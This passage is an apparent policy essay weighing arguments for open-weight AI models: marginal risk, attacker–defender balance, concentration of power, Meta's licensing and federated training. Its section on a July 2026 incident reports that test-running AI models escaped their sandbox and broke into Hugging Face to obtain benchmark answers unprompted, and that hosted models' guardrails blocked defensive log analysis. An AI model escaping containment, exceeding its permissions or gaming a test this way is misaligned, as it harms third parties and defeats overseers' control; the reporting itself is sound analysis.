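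Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they added that this did not make the studies wrong. In their own assessments, they rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop.

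Most of the 25 authors were academics, such as Percy Liang of Stanford, but the group also included Joelle Pineau of Meta, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. The finding about sexual images was inconvenient for those organisations, which makes it more credible.

Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers use it. If ten developers publish models in turn, and each adds three break-ins to the previous total, each can truthfully call its own contribution small even though together they have added 30.

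The measurements have improved little since 2024. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because users may later make the model more dangerous.

The models have changed a great deal since Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find vulnerabilities automatically. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In May 2026 university researchers published ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, as Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science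 fiction that happened*.

Both of those models are closed, which suggests that open models still added little to the most serious hacking risks that spring. But in June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.5 in general ability. General ability is an imperfect guide to hacking skill, but defenders may have only months between the first closed model that can do something dangerous and the first open one.

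In 2024 Ball asked whether anyone really thought that Llama 3.1 made the world more dangerous. He wrote that people who had wanted to ban such models looked "a bit silly", though he allowed that they might turn out to be right about the next generation. In 2026 he reportedly criticised a future dominated by open-source AI. These positions are compatible, since the model he had praised showed no serious dangerous abilities in Meta's own tests, and he had said even then that he was no "open-source maximalist".

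### Attack and defence

Casado's best evidence that defenders gain more is the history of computer security. He recalled on the podcast that people once argued about publishing tools such as Nmap and Metasploit, which find weaknesses in other people's systems. Criminals used them, but so did defenders, and security companies grew out of them. He thinks the law should punish people who misuse such tools rather than restrict the tools.

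Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME in 2024 that Zuckerberg had ignored the advantage attackers have. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Miotti added that a virus can kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years.

Casado is probably right about software, and Miotti about biology. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, so a tool that finds flaws can help defenders at least as much as attackers. Protecting people against a new pathogen usually takes longer. An open model that is good at both programming and biology could therefore make computers more secure while putting people at greater risk, which is a reason to filter out dangerous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

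Another weakness of Zuckerberg's appeal to computing power is that it assumes whoever has the most computers will use them to protect everyone else. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that authoritarian states would use such models against their own people. He also said that AI-powered attacks are far more dangerous for poor countries with weak institutions. Those countries can't count on a company with more computing power to protect them.

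### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and first tried frontier models through paid APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company, and finished the analysis in hours when it would usually take days.

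Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own closed models were responsible. It had been running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer hacking requests than usual. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them, though nobody had told them to attack it.

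Hugging Face said that its monitoring system raised the alarm and that GLM helped with the investigation afterwards. In the popular version of the story, by contrast, a Chinese model caught the intruder after American ones refused, and Forlini wrote that the company used GLM to detect the attack. Hugging Face did not name the blocked models or their country. Forlini reported that the blocked model came from a leading American company, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, identifies Claude Opus and Fable.

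Delangue, who in May had compared restrictions on open models to tying everyone's hands, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the guardrails had impaired defensive security. Hugging Face was more modest in its own disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

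That advice is sound. The incident is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but it has little to do with public scrutiny. Hugging Face benefited because it could run GLM privately and without a provider's guardrails. It did not need to inspect the weights to do this, and criminals can do it too.

Closed developers can also solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models' hacking abilities. But a small company may not have approval when it is attacked, and it may not want to send its stolen passwords to another firm. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

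No Meta model is reported to have been used on either side. Meta's newest open-weight models at the time, the Llama 4 family, were more than a year old. Hugging Face chose a Chinese model that was about a month old. The incident supports publishing capable models, but Meta was not doing that in July 2026. A security team in the same position could now download Muse Spark Open.

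## The argument that wide access prevents concentration of power

Delangue drew a broader lesson from the July attack when he briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He told the council that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI. It's asymmetry of powerful AI", according to his profile on the interview site CEOInterviews.AI (*Clement Delangue*).

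Many supporters of open weights fear that a few companies or governments will control advanced AI, but they differ on what would go wrong. LeCun fears for culture and democracy, Delangue for the economy and the balance of power between countries, and Zuckerberg for humanity's ability to keep AI under control. Open weights help much more with protecting culture and democracy than with keeping AI under control.

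### Diversity of opinion

In 2023, while still at Meta, LeCun wrote on Twitter that regulating open-source AI would let a handful of American and Chinese companies take over AI platforms, which would endanger democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

In January 2026 he told a British parliamentary group that he expects AI assistants to stand between people and most of the information they receive, so people will need many different assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of news media" (CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom*, 2026). In June he said at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, that every model has an implicit bias, as every newspaper does (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*).

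Open weights suit this problem well because an assistant doesn't have to be the best available to offer a different outlook. A public broadcaster in Senegal could download a model and fine-tune it to speak Wolof and follow the broadcaster's editorial standards, for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. The model would probably keep some of its original developer's assumptions.

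Getting people to use the alternative is harder. A country can have hundreds of newspapers while most people read two of them. Meta can put its own assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its Ray-Ban glasses, as Fortune reported in April. A rival assistant built on Meta's free weights would not have that advantage.

LeCun also compared people who want to restrict open models to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press. The comparison is flawed because anyone who owns a book can read all of it, whereas running a model costs money, so owners with more money can get more work from it.

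### Asymmetry of power

Delangue said in Relentless' *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (2025) that AI has "very strong natural tendencies of concentration". He told Turing Post in May 2026 that without open models, one, two or three companies could dominate AI, capture all the value, and create too few jobs to replace those AI destroys. He also argued that closed models increase the "asymmetry of power and capability", because a few people get powerful tools while those who have to defend themselves do not.

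Part of this argument is right. A company that has its own copy of a model, even a second-rate one, doesn't depend, as a renter does, on a seller who can raise the price, retire the model or change it without notice.

But some of Delangue's own statements suggest the effect is limited. In Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), he argued for regulating open models more lightly because the most dangerous capabilities are concentrated in the frontier laboratories. If so, people who download open models don't have the same power as those laboratories. He also told Turing Post that 99% of AI workloads still go to large closed models through paid interfaces. He hopes specialised and local models will eventually handle 95%, but so far use remains very concentrated despite the huge supply of free models.

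Hugging Face is itself an example of concentration. Delangue told Relentless that the platform held more than 6 million models, datasets and apps, and was growing so quickly that a new competitor would be far behind after a day. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to *Clement Delangue*. Delangue says he and his co-founders will keep running it independently.

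Nvidia couldn't take back models that people had already downloaded, and developers could publish new ones elsewhere. Still, Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, would own the main place where people find open models. Delangue listed computing power among the asymmetries he described to the UN, and he has now agreed to work for Nvidia, which sells most of it.

### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others raise. In his August 2026 essay, he argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict. He would rather have many systems that serve different people and businesses and check one another, as competitors do in a market.

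He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were wrong. He argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business.

His example assumes that two people with the same AI lawyer are equally well represented, but one may have far more computing power to run it. Suppose a tenants' association sues a property company, and each side has ten days to search 5 million documents using the same weights. One machine can read 5,000 documents an hour. The company has 1,000 machines and finishes in an hour. The association has one, which reads 1.2 million documents, or 24% of the total, before the deadline. If a single document would decide the case, and it is equally likely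 to be anywhere in the pile, the association has a 24% chance of finding it.

The association is still much better off than if its members had to read the documents themselves. If there were only 500 documents, its one machine would read them all in six minutes, so the company's extra machines would hardly matter. Sharing weights therefore shares a lot of power in small disputes but much less in large ones. The company's advantage would be even greater if it could use its machines to reason for longer about each argument.

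Zuckerberg's own plan would allow this inequality. Meta would offer everyone a free version and auction extra computing power, which he says would direct it to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But bids also depend on wealth, so the property company could outbid the tenants even if the case mattered more to the tenants.

Elsewhere in the essay he relies on the same inequality when he repeats his 2024 argument that defenders, having more computing power, will keep criminals in check. If more computing power gives the police a decisive advantage over criminals with the same weights, it can also give Meta or a government a decisive advantage over everyone else. If it makes little difference, sharing weights does make people more equal, but the police lose the advantage he is counting on.

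He could reply that society should want the police to be stronger than criminals, but not one litigant to be stronger than another. That is reasonable, but publishing weights doesn't determine who owns the computers. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis judged Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Those laboratories can download one another's models but still lack enough computers.

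Zuckerberg recognises an extreme form of this problem. He writes that an AI able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence as others from each gigawatt of power, and so have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. About 1% of the computers would be enough, and 2% would give it roughly twice as much intelligence as everyone else. Publishing the weights of an older model would not prevent this.

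He suggests that several laboratories might reach this stage together and check one another, although this would balance power among laboratories, not among ordinary people. He also wants them to devote the large majority of their computing power to people's own goals. By his figures, that wouldn't be enough. If the public had 98% of the computers and the self-improving system had 2%, the public would direct only about a third of the total intelligence. The laboratories would also have to share the improvements promptly, and people would have to rely on them to do so.

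### Whether Meta can be trusted to spread power

Fight for the Future shares Zuckerberg's support for open source but doesn't want everyone to depend on Meta for it. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, said that if everyone who uses AI ends up running a Meta system, "then we will have lost", even if the system is fully open source. He expects Zuckerberg to run "the Google Android play", which means using free software to win the market and then adding parts that Meta controls.

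Google gave Android's code away, but phone makers also wanted its app store. To get the store, they had to install Google's search app and browser, and in 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for this requirement. Meta could similarly give away a model while controlling the personal agent built on it, including the agent's record of the user's life and its links to WhatsApp and Meta's glasses. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see the user's information. That would protect users' privacy, but they could still find it hard to switch assistants if they couldn't take years of history with them.

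A free licence does let companies build on a product without depending on its developer. Amazon built its Fire tablets on Android's code without Google's apps, and a company could build on Muse Glimmer in the same way. Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive, so it gives large companies less secure independence.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects to the whole project. He pointed out that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought it or anyone else could control far more capable ones. He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to pause advanced AI development (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

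Aguirre challenges the assumption that giving people AI gives them power. If agents don't reliably do what their users want, billions of agents could check one another while people lost control of all of them. Zuckerberg argues in the essay that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, the problem of aligning agents with individuals will have been solved. That doesn't follow, because people often trust products that later prove dangerous, and an agent could handle a million shopping lists well and still fail at something rarer and more important. Aguirre's pause also has a problem, because somebody would need the power to enforce it, and Zuckerberg fears that kind of central control.

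Meta is also an odd advocate for dispersing power, because Zuckerberg controls it. He owns about 13% of its shares but has about 61% of the votes, since most of his shares carry ten votes each. He acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled" and writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. His remedy is the independent board's new say over safety criteria and releases. He adds that the heads of all the frontier labs have extensive authority over releases, and he encourages the other labs to adopt similar arrangements.

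This is better than no check, but someone with most of the votes can replace the directors. The arrangement also fails to address what Zuckerberg himself calls the most dangerous scenario, in which leading laboratories are "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". As he describes it, the board could object to an unsafe release, but it has no power to make Meta publish a safe model that the company would rather keep.

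### Meta's retreat and return

In April 2026 Meta showed how easily it could stop publishing its models' weights. Fortune called Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because Meta offered it to outside developers only as a private preview for selected partners. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), but nobody outside Meta could make him keep that promise. Muse Glimmer came out sixteen months after Llama 4.

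The public kept its access to strong open models in that time. People still had the Llama models they had downloaded, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open models released around the same time as Muse Spark, beat it on most benchmarks, according to SemiAnalysis. This is good evidence that open weights can survive one company's change of mind if several others are publishing too, but it gives little reason to rely on Meta. The Chinese companies could also change their minds, and LeCun had told the parliamentary group in January that "Neither the US nor China should dominate this space."

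In December 2025, before Muse Spark appeared, Delangue told Relentless that he trusts incentives more than people. He said that a company that sells access to its models can spend the revenue on training better ones, and then finds it very difficult to keep sharing. Meta has since started selling access to its models.

LeCun was fairly gentle about Meta, his former employer. In January he said that it "used to be a leader in providing open-source systems" and that "we've lost ground" over the past year. At VivaTech, when the journalist Steven Levy remarked that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch, LeCun answered, "Carrying the PyTorch." PyTorch is a free software library, created at Meta, that many researchers use to build models. Meta handed it to an independent foundation in 2022, which is a stronger safeguard against concentrated power, but has not done the same with its models.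 LeCun was much harsher about Anthropic, which he accused of lobbying to make open source illegal, a position Amodei denies holding.

Supporters welcomed Meta's return. Hugging Face (2026) greeted Muse Glimmer as "Great news from the OGs of open source LLMs!" and made its software work with the model from the first day. This fits Delangue's statement to Turing Post in May that companies could reasonably publish a small model and keep the big one closed. He objected only when they blamed safety for a business decision. That objection might apply to Meta, since Wang cited security as well as performance in explaining why its most advanced models stay closed.

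Lambert announced that "US open weights are back!" when Meta released Muse Spark Open. He wrote that the best American open models had gone from "largely irrelevant" for people who need top performance to "behind but relevant". He counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one if Meta's and Reflection's models were left out. He thought the complicated licence was an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back.

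Some observers suspected that Meta had damaged the model during safety training, because it scored below the closed Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks it more likely that Meta started from the older Muse Spark 1.2 and that making it safer lowered its score on the index by only about a point. Either way, Meta was keeping stronger models closed, including Muse Wonder, when it wrote in its announcement that "we want everyone to have access to the best models".

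### Project Tapestry

LeCun's alternative would not depend on one company's decisions. He is promoting Project Tapestry through the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. Participating countries would train a model together through federated learning, which lets them combine what they learn from their data without handing the data over. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
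2. Each trains its copy on its own data, using its own computers.
3. Each sends the changed weights to a coordinator and keeps the data at home.
4. The coordinator averages the changes and sends everyone the new version.
5. They repeat the process many times.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.56 in India, 0.52 in Switzerland and 0.48 in the United Arab Emirates. The coordinator averages these and sends back 0.52. Each country has influenced the result without seeing the others' documents.

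LeCun told the parliamentary group that the finished model could perform "as if it had been trained on the entire set of data". That is the best case, because participants' changes can conflict when their data are very different, and averaging the changes then loses some of what each has learned. Each country would still have the weights and could build assistants suited to its own languages and culture, which is the diversity LeCun wants. If one member left, the others could keep training the model, whereas the supply of new open models from Meta depends on Meta alone.

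The members would still have to agree on how much each country counts, and whoever sets that rule has power over the model. If India had eight times as much data as each other member and the coordinator weighted the average by data, the new value would be 0.548 instead of 0.52. Computing power also remains a problem. CFA Institute notes that countries would need trusted coordination, secure cloud facilities, reliable energy and sustained investment, so the poorest would probably have the least influence and the least capacity to use the model.

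Levy asked LeCun when Tapestry would happen, and LeCun replied, "It's happening now." As evidence, he cited national models from Switzerland (by the universities ETH and EPFL), the UAE (K2) and India (BharatGen), according to French Tech Journal. Those projects show that countries will pay to build their own models. But each country trained its model separately, so the projects don't show that many countries can train a competitive model together.
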